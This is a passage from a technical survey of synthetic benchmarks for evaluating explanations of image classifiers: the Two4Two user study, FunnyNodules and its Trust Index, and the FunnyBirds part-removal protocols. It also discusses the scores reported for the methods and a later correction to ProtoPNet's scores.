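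The second group saw counterfactuals, versions of a picture altered to change the network's output. Sixt and colleagues used an invertible network, which turns a picture $x$ into a list of features $z = \varphi(x)$ and can turn any such list back into a picture. The logit is $w^T z + b$, so moving the features along $w$ changes it by a known amount:

$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w), \qquad \text{change in logit} = \alpha\, w^T w$$

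Each row showed one animal at several values of $\alpha$, gradually becoming more Peeky or more Stretchy.

The third group saw concepts, which were patterns that an algorithm had extracted from one of the network's inner layers. Each concept came with example images with the corresponding regions highlighted. The study did not test ordinary attribution maps, and this condition was the closest to one. All three conditions explained the same network, which had a test accuracy of 96.7%.

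Participants watched tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests and then rated five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the network. According to the answer key, legs, colour and block shape were relevant, while background and posture were not. Guessing gives 50% on average, and someone who noticed only the legs and called everything else irrelevant would score 60%. After the researchers removed answers that showed serious misunderstandings, 192 participants remained. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

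| Condition | Participants | Overall | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted grid | 71 | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 |
| Counterfactuals | 62 | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Concepts | 59 | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |

Counterfactuals were not significantly better overall than the sorted grid (P = 0.441). With about 65 people per group, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but it found no sign of a large one. On single attributes, Sixt and colleagues found that counterfactuals helped people identify the legs and the colour bias but made them worse at dismissing the background. They had not registered these comparisons in advance, but they did correct for the number of tests.

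Participants made mistakes about the background because the counterfactuals changed it slightly. Sixt and colleagues trained a second network to read attribute values from pictures and applied it to the counterfactuals. Along a typical row, the background changed by 0.045 on a scale of about 0 to 1. Twenty-one participants mentioned the change, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered. Block shape changed by 0.624, nearly as much as leg position at 0.662, although the legs had a far stronger effect on the output. This distortion could not be detected from the participants' answers, which only rated attributes as relevant or irrelevant. The size of a visible change in a counterfactual is therefore a poor guide to how much the network relies on the attribute.

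The concepts did worse than guessing on every attribute. About 81% of the people who saw them called the background relevant, while only 46% called the legs relevant. One participant complained that every image had at least the whole animal highlighted, when the legs and part of the spine would have been enough. Others couldn't tell whether a highlighted animal stood for colour, shape or rotation. A shared mask would be expected to cause these difficulties. But the concepts also correlated only weakly with the output (0.21 to 0.34), so the poor result can't be attributed to highlighting alone.

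Some participants failed for reasons unrelated to the explanation. They expected a relevant colour to separate the animals perfectly, so they dismissed colour when they saw both red and blue Stretchies. Most people who reasoned this way missed the bias. Users can therefore draw the wrong conclusion even when a method presents the right evidence, and only a study with people can detect this.

### FunnyNodules: a rule with interacting attributes

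*FunnyNodules* (Gallée, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to medical images. Radiologists use features such as roundness and margin sharpness to judge whether a lung nodule is likely to be malignant. FunnyNodules draws abstract grey ellipses with six such attributes. Roundness (from round to oval), spiculation (spikes on the outline), edge sharpness, size and intensity each run from 1 to 5, and an internal structure is present or absent. The generator distorts the outline to make spikes, blurs it to soften the edge and adds a small textured patch for the internal structure.

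The class also runs from 1 to 5, and users can define their own rule for it. In the standard rule, the effect of roundness on the target score depends on the internal structure:

| | Round (1–2) | Middle (3) | Oval (4–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No internal structure | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Internal structure | +2 | 0 | −2 |

If half the nodules have an internal structure, the average effect of roundness is about zero. Changing roundness alone and averaging over all nodules could make roundness seem irrelevant, as could the $R^2$ in Two4Two. Gallée and colleagues therefore also varied roundness separately for nodules with and without the internal structure, keeping the other attributes at 3.

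The FunnyNodules experiment used five models. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, both standard convolutional networks, predicted the attributes and the class side by side. HierViT, Proto-Caps and a Concept Bottleneck Model predict the attributes first and derive the class from them. The models followed most attributes well. For example, when spiculation went from 1 to 5, HierViT's predicted class rose by 1.63 on average, compared with 1.4 under the rule. For roundness, the models learned the correct relationship only for nodules without an internal structure. The experiment can therefore be used to score claims such as "rounder would mean a lower class here", which cannot be expressed as a mask.

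Accuracy gave little warning of this failure. Gallée and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it is within one step of the true value, a lenient standard on a five-point scale. If all five values were equally common, random guesses would pass 52% of the time. The table shows this accuracy for the class, followed by the researchers' Trust Index, for training sets of 100, 500 and 1,800 images:

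| Model | Accuracy, 100 | Accuracy, 500 | Accuracy, 1,800 | Index, 100 | Index, 500 | Index, 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.828 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.225 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.824 | 1.000 | 0.998 | −0.242 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| HierViT | 0.848 | 0.982 | 0.997 | −0.240 | −0.024 | −0.003 |
| Proto-Caps | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.299 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Concept Bottleneck | 0.478 | 0.498 | 0.952 | −1.341 | −1.222 | −0.083 |

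The Trust Index compares the class accuracy $P$ with the mean attribute accuracy $\bar{A}$:

$$TI = P - \frac{\bar{A}}{P}$$

A positive value is meant to indicate that a model predicts the class well without having learned the attributes. A negative value means that the model recognises the attributes but has not learned how they determine the class. The Concept Bottleneck Model with 100 images clearly has the second problem. Its class accuracy is 0.478, while solving the formula for $\bar{A}$ gives an attribute accuracy of about 0.87.

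Smaller values of the index are harder to interpret. The index is zero when $\bar{A} = P^2$, so a model with both accuracies at 0.828 would get −0.172. Most of ResNet-50's −0.225 with 100 images therefore comes from the formula. Gallée and colleagues recommend the index for comparisons and don't set a threshold. Even a value of zero would not show that the model relies on the attributes, because ResNet-50 predicts attributes and class in parallel and could predict all the attributes correctly without using them to predict the class.

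For each attribute, HierViT and Proto-Caps also show a prototype, a training image whose value for that attribute is closest to the one they detected. Because the generator recorded every value, Gallée and colleagues could check whether the prototype matched the nodule. With 1,800 training images, HierViT's prototypes were correct to within one step in 88% of cases for edge sharpness and at least 96% for the other attributes, though internal structure had to match exactly. Proto-Caps ranged from 86% for size to nearly 100% for intensity. When the researchers computed the class from the prototypes alone, accuracy was 0.977 for HierViT and 0.988 for Proto-Caps. This is better evidence than the Trust Index that the models' decisions depend on the attributes, though it still allows errors of one step.

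FunnyNodules also has a separate mask for each attribute, such as the spikes for spiculation, a ring around the border for edge sharpness and the textured patch for internal structure. Gallée and colleagues compared these masks with HierViT's attention maps for a few nodules, without reporting scores, and saw only limited agreement because the maps mostly followed the general outline. Separate masks work only for attributes that occupy different places. Size and intensity both have the whole nodule as their mask, so a map can't separate them, just as it can't separate a cube's colour from its shape.

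## FunnyBirds: removing body parts to measure their importance

Sixt and colleagues re-rendered their Two4Two animals with one attribute changed to find out what the network relied on. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) used the same method to score explanations. They render the same scene of a cartoon bird with and without its beak, and record how far the network's output for the bird's class falls when the beak is removed. This drop measures the beak's importance, and a good attribution map should give the beak a score that reflects it.

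This kind of re-rendering is a part intervention. It takes the answer key from the trained network, whereas CLEVR-XAI and SMERF take theirs from the label rule.

Removing a part from a rendered bird also avoids having to choose what replaces deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* computed the deletion score of more than 15 attribution methods for a ResNet-50 on over 2,000 ImageNet pictures, and the ranking of the methods depended heavily on how the deleted pixels were filled. The fillings included noise, a single value, shuffled or averaged neighbouring pixels, and versions that kept part of the picture's frequency content.

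### Building the birds

The generator builds every bird by adding five parts to the same neutral body. There are 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings, which differ in shape, colour or both. This gives 4 × 3 × 4 × 9 × 6 = 2,592 possible birds, and Hesse and colleagues drew 50 of them at random as the classes. A bird's combination of parts determines its label.

FunnyBirds uses the smallest parts that have an everyday name and are attached to the body. The body always stays in the picture, so removing one part never leaves another floating. The two eyes count as one part, as do the two feet and the two wings.

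FunnyBirds is modeled on CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs that researchers often use to test explanations. *Tell me why* (2025) points out that such collections lack precise part outlines, so evaluations draw a fixed-size box around a point that marks the beak or the wing. FunnyBirds has a pixel-exact mask for every part.

The dataset has 50,000 training and 500 test images, with random background objects, lighting and viewpoints. The designers also tried more realistic backgrounds and textures, which made little difference. A human expert classified 97.4% of the test images correctly. When Hesse and colleagues removed all five parts, classification was no better than guessing, which shows that the background doesn't reveal the class.

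### Training on incomplete birds

A network that has seen only complete birds might react unpredictably to one without a beak. To prevent this, Hesse and colleagues removed between zero and five randomly chosen parts from the birds in half of the training images. Complete birds of every class have all five parts, so a bird with a part missing can't be mistaken for a complete bird of another class.

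But an incomplete bird may fit several classes. Every class that has all the remaining parts counts as a correct label, and the training loss is the usual classification loss averaged over these classes, so the network should divide its probability equally among them. With 50 classes drawn at random from 2,592 combinations of parts, a bird with only its beak left fits about 13 classes on average. A bird with beak, eyes and feet fits about two, and a bird with no parts fits all 50.

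Because of this training, the network has already seen every kind of incomplete bird used in the later tests, which avoids the distribution shift of a deletion test. Unlike ROAR, FunnyBirds needs only one network to test all the attribution methods, the same one that the maps explain.

Because the test needs a network trained for it, researchers must retrain a classifier that is already in use before they can score its maps on FunnyBirds. This training may also change what the network relies on. A network that saw only complete birds could learn the few parts that distinguish the classes and ignore the rest. In FunnyBirds any part may be the only one left, so the network has a reason to learn all five. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) extend the idea to photographs in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* and acknowledge that this sort of training "could alter the model's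 behavior".

### Turning an explanation into part scores

The drops are measured for each part, but an attribution map has a score for each pixel, and other explanations have no pixel scores. Hesse and colleagues therefore define two interface functions that translate each type of explanation into a common form. $PI$ gives every part an importance score, and $P$ returns the set of parts that are important according to the explanation, given a threshold $t$.

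| Explanation | Part importance $PI$ | Important parts $P$ |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution map, or attention map from a transformer | sum of the scores inside the part's mask | parts with more than a share $t$ of the map's total |
| Map that marks each pixel as important or not (LIME) | undefined | parts with at least a share $t$ of their pixels marked |
| Prototypes (ProtoPNet) | sum of the prototypes' scores inside the part | parts with at least a share $t$ of their pixels inside the prototypes' boxes |

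The ProtoPNet network classifies a picture by comparing its patches with prototypes, which are stored patches from training images. Each prototype contributes a box around the patch it matches, and the score in the box is the similarity multiplied by the weight that links the prototype to the class.

For attribution maps, FunnyBirds enlarges the part masks with a 5 by 5 pixel square so that scores on a part's edge count too. This affects small parts most. The mask of a 6 by 6 pixel eye grows to 10 by 10, almost three times its original area, while the mask of a 40 by 40 pixel wing grows by about a fifth.

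The scores keep their signs. In an example from the public code, *FunnyBirds Framework* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023), the tail scores 0.32, the eyes −0.04, the wings and feet about −0.50 each, and the beak −1.25. The beak ranks last even though it has the largest absolute score. This is the right order for predicting how much the output for a class drops when a part is removed, because removing evidence against the class should raise that output.

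The code also tries 80 thresholds and keeps the one that best balances marking too few parts against marking too many. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), which uses the same tests, gives the range as 0.01 to 0.50. For Input×Gradient on a ResNet-50, the best threshold was about 0.016, so a part with less than 2% of the map's total could count as important.

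Hesse and colleagues accept that there may be no single correct way to define these functions and advise caution when comparing different types of explanation. LIME, for instance, has no part importance, so two of the six protocols below can't score it.

### Four protocols for completeness

Completeness means that an explanation covers everything the network's decision depended on. The first protocol, the controlled synthetic data check, is the only one of the six that takes its answer from the label rule. It uses sufficient part sets, which are sets of parts that identify the class by themselves. Take four invented birds with three parts each:

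| Bird | Beak | Wings | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | short | red | round |
| B | short | blue | round |
| C | long | red | round |
| D | long | blue | forked |

No single part identifies bird A. It shares its short beak with B, its red wings with C, and its round tail with both. Only A has both the short beak and the red wings, so these two parts form a sufficient set. Bird D has two such sets, its forked tail alone and its beak and wings together.

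Let $S_i$ be the sufficient sets of an image's class and $N$ the number of images. The check measures how much of the best-matching set the explanation includes:

$$\mathrm{CSDC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_i \frac{|P \cap S_i|}{|S_i|}$$

An explanation of bird A that marks the beak and the tail scores 0.5, because it includes one of the two parts in the only sufficient set. Marking the same parts on bird D scores 1, because they include the forked tail. Hesse and colleagues leave out misclassified images, since the network may not have used any sufficient set for them.

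Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, show the sets for two test images. The first bird has four sets of three parts, all of which include the beak. The second has only one set, the tail and the wings. This second list is probably incomplete. The classes use so few of the possible part combinations that the beak, eyes, feet and tail together would also identify a bird about nine times in ten. If the lists contain only the smallest sets, a network could classify the second bird from those four parts, and a faithful explanation would score only 0.5.

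The preservation check and the deletion check go back to the network. Write $\hat{y}(x)$ for the class the network predicts for image $x$, $x_P$ for the same bird with only its important parts, and $x_{-P}$ for the bird without them. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise:

$$\mathrm{PC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left[\hat{y}(x_P) = \hat{y}(x)\right] \qquad \mathrm{DC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left[\hat{y}(x_{-P}) \neq \hat{y}(x)\right]$$

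The important parts should be enough to keep the prediction, and removing them should change it. Suppose again that the explanation of bird A marks the beak and the tail. With only these parts left, the bird fits A and B equally well, so the model could predict either. Without them, only the red wings remain, which fit A and C, so the model is about equally likely to predict either of those.

An explanation that marks all five parts of every FunnyBird as important would do very well on all three protocols. It would include every sufficient set of parts, and the preservation check would have nothing to remove. The deletion check would remove all five parts, and the network would then classify only about one image in 50 correctly.

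Hesse and colleagues added the distractibility protocol to penalise such explanations. They remove each bird part and each background object in turn and call it unimportant if the output for the class drops by less than 5%. With $U$ as the set of unimportant parts and objects, the score is

$$\mathrm{D} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{|P \cap U|}{|U|}$$

The penalty for the same mistake shrinks as the number of unimportant background objects grows. Suppose one bird part is unimportant and a map marks the whole bird but nothing in the background. The score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, with two unimportant background objects and 1 − 1/10, or 0.90, with nine.

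The 5% limit has a weakness too, because it is a percentage of the logit, the network's raw score for a class before it becomes a probability. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change which parts count as important. If removing a part lowers a logit of 10 by 0.8, the drop is 8% and the part counts as important. If every logit were higher by 10, the same drop would be 4% of 20 and the part would count as unimportant.

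The final completeness score gives distractibility the same weight as the other three together:

$$\mathrm{Completeness} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mathrm{CSDC} + \mathrm{PC} + \mathrm{DC}}{3} + \mathrm{D}\right)$$

### Single deletion

None of these four protocols tests whether an explanation puts the parts in the right order of importance. Single deletion does, by removing one part at a time and comparing the ranking of the drops with the ranking of the explanation's scores. Here is an invented bird for which the network's logit is 12 when all the parts are present:

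| Part removed | Logit | Drop | Rank by drop | Explanation's score | Rank by explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1 | 30 | 2 |
| Wings | 7.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 40 | 1 |
| Beak | 9.0 | 3.0 | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| Feet | 10.8 | 1.2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Eyes | 11.6 | 0.4 | 5 | 8 | 4 |

The explanation has swapped tail with wings and feet with eyes. Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. If $d$ is the difference between a part's two ranks, the squared differences here add up to 4, so

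$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{5\,(5^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{24}{120} = 0.8$$

The protocol averages this correlation over all images and rescales it to run from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n$$

The score for this bird is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, so a result of 0.55 is barely better than chance. A random ranking can also score well on a single bird, because 8 of the 120 possible orders of five parts reach a correlation of at least 0.8. Only the average over many birds is therefore informative.

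Ranks do not reflect the size of the drops. Hesse and colleagues (2024) point out that this makes different networks comparable, because larger logits do not raise a network's score. But swapping two parts with almost equal drops also lowers the score as much as swapping two with very different drops. Suppose the tail causes a drop of 6 and the other four parts cause drops of 0.01 to 0.04. An explanation that ranks the tail first and the others at random correctly identifies the only part with a large effect, but it scores only 0.75 on average.

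### Target sensitivity

Unlike CLEVR-XAI, the target sensitivity protocol can detect a method that gives the same map for every possible answer, because it uses explanations of two classes that are both wrong for the bird in the picture. Each class shares exactly two parts with the bird, and the two pairs don't overlap. For example, the first class might have the same beak and eyes, and the second the same wings and tail.

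Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the explanations for the two classes, and let $PI_1$ and $PI_2$ be the summed importance of the first and second pair of parts. The beak and eyes should score higher in the explanation for the first class than in the one for the second, and the reverse should hold for the wings and tail:

$$\mathrm{TS} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big(\left[PI_1(e_1) > PI_1(e_2)\right] + \left[PI_2(e_2) > PI_2(e_1)\right]\Big)$$

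A method that ignores the class gives two identical maps and scores 0, because neither inequality holds. If the maps differed at random, the score would be about 0.5. Hesse and colleagues use only images for which the network passes a similar test. Removing the beak and eyes must lower the output for the first class more than removing the wings and tail does, and removing the wings and tail must lower the output for the second class more.

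The protocol compares amounts across two maps, so a difference in their overall strength can affect the result. Take these invented sums:

| | Beak and eyes | Wings and tail |
|---|---|---|
| Map for the first class | 6 | 5 |
| Map for the second class | 3 | 4 |

Each map gives more attribution to the pair that belongs to its own class. The first comparison holds because 6 is more than 3, but the second fails because 4 is less than 5, so the image scores 0.5. It would score 1 if both maps had the same total.

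### The combined score

Hesse and colleagues average completeness, single deletion and target sensitivity into one number, though they doubt that a single score is enough to compare methods properly. They also report the network's accuracy and the share of background objects that are unimportant to the network by the 5% limit. They include the background figure because a map that marked everything would be correct for a network that reacted to the whole picture.

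The test set has only 500 images because some methods are slow. RISE would need about 50 hours on a powerful graphics processor to explain 2,500 images. Hesse and colleagues tested whether 500 were enough by evaluating two attribution methods on three networks with 500 and with 2,500 images. The combined score changed by at most 0.009. The preservation check score changed by up to 0.106, so small differences between methods on that check are unreliable.

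### When either of two parts is enough

Single deletion treats the drop caused by removing a part as that part's importance. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes a simplified version of the network that handles each part separately, and that the real network may not work this way. They argue that the network is its own exact explanation but is too complex to understand, so any useful explanation has to simplify. They also see little sense yet in testing for anything beyond single parts, because most methods give each part a single score.

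The assumption fails when one part can stand in for another. Imagine a network that recognises a bird by its wings or its tail, and for which either is enough. Let $w$, $t$, $f$, $b$ and $e$ be 1 if the wings, tail, feet, beak and eyes are present and 0 if they are missing, and let the logit be

$$10\max(w,t) + 2f + b + 0.5e$$

The last column of the table shows the Shapley values, again averaged over all orders of adding the parts.

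| Removed | Logit | Drop | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 13.5 | | |
| wings | 13.5 | 0 | 5 |
| tail | 13.5 | 0 | 5 |
| feet | 11.5 | 2 | 2 |
| beak | 12.5 | 1 | 1 |
| eyes | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| wings and tail | 3.5 | 10 | |

The wings and tail account for 10 of the 13.5 points, but removing either one alone changes nothing, so single deletion ranks them last, below the eyes. An explanation that matched the Shapley values would have a rank correlation of −0.58 and a score of 0.21, far worse than a random ranking. One that assigned the wings and tail zero importance would get the maximum score of 1. The distractibility protocol makes the same error, because it counts both parts as unimportant and penalises any explanation that marks them as important.

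*Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) takes the opposite view of such cases. It constructs pairs of features where either one is sufficient for the output, and argues that a good method should give both equal credit.

The preservation and deletion checks can detect the problem because they remove several parts together. Suppose an explanation marks only the feet and the beak. Keeping just those two parts reduces the logit from 13.5 to 3, and the network may well choose another class. Removing them leaves the logit at 10.5, and the network probably chooses the same class. The explanation would score poorly on both checks despite a perfect score on single deletion.

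This kind of redundancy is likely common in FunnyBirds. With 50 random classes, a bird missing one part still fits only its own class in about 92% of cases. For those birds, the training described above pushes the network to give that class full probability with or without the part. Removing the part may still lower the logit, because many different logit values give a probability close to 1. But training does little to determine the size of each drop, and single deletion ranks the parts by these sizes.

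In practice, one part may only partly make up for the loss of another. *TempShap* (2026) tested this on time series in which two inputs were equally noisy copies of one signal. Removing one input at a time credited the pair with about half of its joint value, because the remaining copy partly made up for the missing one. When the two inputs were only weakly correlated, the shortfall disappeared.

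*DECAF* (You, 2026) raises a related objection, that comparing two complete pictures shows only the net effect of a change. Its method reveals both pictures gradually and compares the network's outputs at each stage. In the example above, it could detect a response to the wings while the tail was still hidden. But it would classify that response as "fragility" rather than evidence, because the wings make no difference once the whole bird is visible.

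A more direct remedy is to remove sets of parts. For language models, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) adds up an explanation's scores for each set of inputs and checks whether these sums rank the sets in the same order as the measured effects of removing them. FunnyBirds would suit such a test well because five parts allow only 32 versions of each bird. The whole test set would need 16,000 renderings, all of a kind that the network saw in training. Researchers could use them to compute exact Shapley values for the parts and see which parts can substitute for each other.

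However, no set of five scores could match all 32 results in the example. If the wings and tail get 5 each, their sum correctly predicts the drop of 10 when both are missing, but each score wrongly predicts a drop of 5 when only one is missing.

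## What FunnyBirds found and what was disputed

Hesse and colleagues scored 24 pairings of a network with an explanation method. They applied six methods to each of three standard classifiers: the convolutional networks VGG16 and ResNet-50, and the transformer ViT-B/16. They applied two more methods to the transformer alone. The other four pairings each combine a network built to be interpretable with its own kind of explanation.

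### Scores for the 24 pairings

Each cell gives completeness, correctness and contrastivity, in that order. The absolute version of Integrated Gradients ignores the signs of the scores.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.95, 0.67, 0.92 | 0.86, 0.59, 0.98 | 0.88, 0.65, 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 0.97, 0.69, 0.84 | 0.87, 0.53, 0.86 | 0.92, 0.63, 0.74 |
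| Grad-CAM | 0.91, 0.75, 0.93 | 0.74, 0.55, 0.78 | 0.81, 0.70, 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.79, 0.73, 0.83 | 0.70, 0.56, 0.61 | 0.78, 0.79, 0.75 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.84, 0.55, 0.69 | 0.58, 0.54, 0.80 | 0.54, 0.51, 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.91, –, – | 0.86, –, – | 0.90, –, – |

The published table has a 0 wherever the table here has a dash. LIME's overall score of about 0.30 is therefore not a valid measurement, because it includes zeros for correctness and contrastivity, and the tests for these do not apply to LIME.

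The other six pairings were as follows, with the published overall score in the last column:

| Explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Chefer LRP (ViT-B/16) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| B-cos network | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| X-DNN | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Rollout (ViT-B/16) | 0.81 | 0.76 | – | – |
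| ProtoPNet | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Chefer LRP adapts LRP to transformers, and Rollout combines a transformer's attention weights across layers. A B-cos network reduces each forward pass to one linear transformation of the image, whose weights form the attribution map. An X-DNN has no bias terms, so Integrated Gradients is quick to compute.

BagNet ranked first. It classifies each patch of 33 by 33 pixels separately and adds up the results, so its map shows what each patch contributed. Hesse and colleagues suggest that it does well because an attribution map can more closely represent a network that processes pixels more independently. The single deletion protocol also assumes that each part acts on its own. BagNet comes closer to meeting that assumption than the other networks, so part of its lead may come from how well it fits the test.

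Among the methods that work on any of the three networks, Integrated Gradients has the best average overall score, 0.83. Its absolute version averages 0.78, Grad-CAM 0.74, RISE 0.72 and Input×Gradient 0.63. Integrated Gradients leads because of its completeness and contrastivity scores. Its average correctness score is 0.64, lower than RISE's 0.69 and Grad-CAM's 0.67, so someone who wants to know which part mattered most would have little reason to prefer it.

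Ignoring the signs of the attribution scores slightly raised the completeness of Integrated Gradients on every network but lowered its contrastivity by at least 0.08, and by 0.17 on the transformer. Hesse and colleagues suggest that negative scores help identify regions that do not belong to the class in question.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the network. Grad-CAM has an overall score of 0.86 on VGG16, the same as Integrated Gradients, but only 0.69 on ResNet-50 and 0.66 on the transformer, where its contrastivity is no better than guessing. Retraining the networks changed the overall scores of two other methods by at most 0.039, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain drops this large. Hesse and colleagues attribute the low completeness of coarse methods such as Grad-CAM to poor localisation of small parts. This fits the result on ResNet-50 but not on VGG16,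 which has a finer final feature grid and where Grad-CAM's completeness is 0.91.

### Why correctness is low

A correctness score $s$ corresponds to an average rank correlation of $2s - 1$. The best score in the tables, 0.79 for RISE on the transformer, is therefore a correlation of 0.58. Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 has a correlation of 0.18. Input×Gradient has correlations between 0.02 and 0.10, close to what a random order of the parts would give.

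Hesse and colleagues offer two explanations. The methods may find the important areas but fail to convey how important each one is. Or an attribution map may be too simple to describe the network, in which case no set of five part scores could be right.

Rendering all 32 versions of each bird would help separate these explanations. Researchers could look for the five scores whose sums best match the network's 32 outputs. If the match is close for most birds, a good map exists and the methods have failed to produce it. If even the best five scores match poorly, the problem lies with maps in general.

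Distant parts cannot interact in BagNet's patches, so a simple map should describe the model unusually well. Yet its correctness score is only 0.76, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, possibly because the map and the deletion test measure different things. For example, if the patches around the beak contribute 5 to the class score, but 3 when the beak is gone and the body shows through, the map gives the beak 5 while removing it lowers the score by 2.

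### Do the explanations make sense to people?

Hesse and colleagues also used the part masks for two studies of coherence, which is how reasonable an explanation looks to a person. Such studies usually require human participants.

The first study concerned ProtoPNet, whose explanations match patches of the picture with prototypes. A match is hard to understand when the two show different parts, such as a beak and a foot. Of 1,000 patches from test images, only 510 touched a part that also appeared in the matching prototype. Another 227 touched only parts that the prototype did not share, and 263 touched no bird part.

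Some of the 510 matches may themselves be accidental. Four or five different parts appeared in 18.5% of the patches, and a patch with that many will share a part with almost any prototype that shows one. Hesse and colleagues also assume that different types of part do not look alike to people, which they consider reasonable for their cartoon birds but debatable for photographs.

The other study tested Counterfactual Visual Explanations, a method that Goyal and colleagues published in 2019. It takes pictures of two different classes and swaps cells between the network's internal grids for them, choosing the swaps that push the output most strongly towards the other class. It then highlights the places where it made the swaps. Unlike the counterfactuals in the Two4Two study, it does not produce a new picture. Hesse and colleagues counted the swaps that did not touch the same part in both birds,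 using VGG16:

| | Same viewpoint | Different viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Birds differ in one part | 1.65 | 1.30 |
| Birds differ in several parts | 2.75 | 2.62 |

The number of differing parts affected the number of mismatched swaps more than the viewpoint did. But the birds in the bottom row differ in about four parts (4.07 on average with the same viewpoint), so the method probably needed more swaps overall. Per differing part, the number of mismatched swaps falls from 1.65 to about 0.68. The share of all swaps that were mismatched is unknown without the total number of swaps.

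The top row is more informative, because the method made more than one mismatched swap per pair even though these birds differ in only one part. This shows that a person would struggle to learn anything from the highlighted places. They may still be accurate about the network, which may really respond to a foot in place of a beak.

### The dispute over ProtoPNet

ProtoPNet's correctness score of 0.24 corresponds to a rank correlation of −0.52. This is odd because an explanation unrelated to the network would have a correctness score of about 0.5. Hesse and colleagues blamed poor localisation and matches that make no sense to people, but those faults should move the score towards 0.5 rather than far below it.

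Opłatek and colleagues questioned how FunnyBirds turns ProtoPNet's explanation into part scores. For each prototype, the network computes a map of how strongly each place in the picture resembles the prototype. FunnyBirds reduces this similarity map to a box with a single value, based on the highest similarity, and assigns that value to every pixel of each part inside the box. In one example, the box covered almost the whole bird and gave the eyes a score of 333, although the similarity map gave them 0.

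Opłatek and colleagues instead multiply each prototype's whole similarity map by its weight, add up the maps, and sum the result inside each part's mask. A part counts as important if it holds more than a set share of the total. The same rule is used for attribution maps.

The conference paper by Opłatek and colleagues reported that correctness rose from 0.24 to 0.73 with this change. It compared the published score with results from their own code and networks, because Hesse and colleagues had not yet released theirs. After the release, Opłatek and colleagues found an error in the original code that had distorted the published scores. They describe the correction in an erratum, which allows a cleaner comparison. The overall scores in the last row are calculated from the other figures with the FunnyBirds formula.

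| | Boxes, as published | Boxes, error fixed | Similarity maps, error fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled synthetic data check | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Preservation check | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Deletion check | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Distractibility | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Correctness | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Contrastivity | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Overall | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Fixing the error accounts for 0.51 of the 0.59 gain in correctness. The erratum does not describe the error, but the wrong and corrected scores add up to about 1 for both correctness and contrastivity, as they would if the code had ranked the parts in reverse.

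The new way of reading part scores has a smaller but still noticeable effect. Correctness and contrastivity each rise by 0.08, while the first three completeness checks fall. Opłatek and colleagues explain the fall by saying that boxes mark too many parts as important, which inflates those checks. The conference paper had shown a much larger drop in the preservation check, from 0.91 to 0.40.

Together, the two changes raise ProtoPNet's correctness from the lowest of any pairing to higher than any in the original comparison. This result may not extend to other versions of ProtoPNet. In the conference experiments, similarity maps had a correctness of 0.73 with ResNet-50 as the underlying network, but 0.48 with VGG19 and 0.49 with DenseNet169, both no better than chance.

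Opłatek and colleagues conclude that similarity maps fit ProtoPNet better and cite the changed scores as evidence. The drops in the network's output do not depend on how anyone reads the explanation, so the maps' better correlation with those drops shows that they contain information about importance that the boxes lose. The argument is therefore not circular, as it would be if it rested on a preference for higher scores. Boxes are still a fair test of what ProtoPNet shows its users, and the 1,000 patches in the coherence study were boxes of this kind.

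Both versions share a more basic problem with location. Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025), in *SIC*, cite an earlier theoretical result that a position in a deep convolutional network's internal grid does not necessarily correspond to the same position in the picture. A similarity map drawn over the bird may therefore mark the wrong part.

### One explanation, three sets of part scores

*Tell me why* introduced a new prototype network, ProtoFM, and a third way to read part scores. This method divides each prototype's contribution to the class score among the locations assigned to that prototype, so the values across all prototypes and locations add up to the class score.

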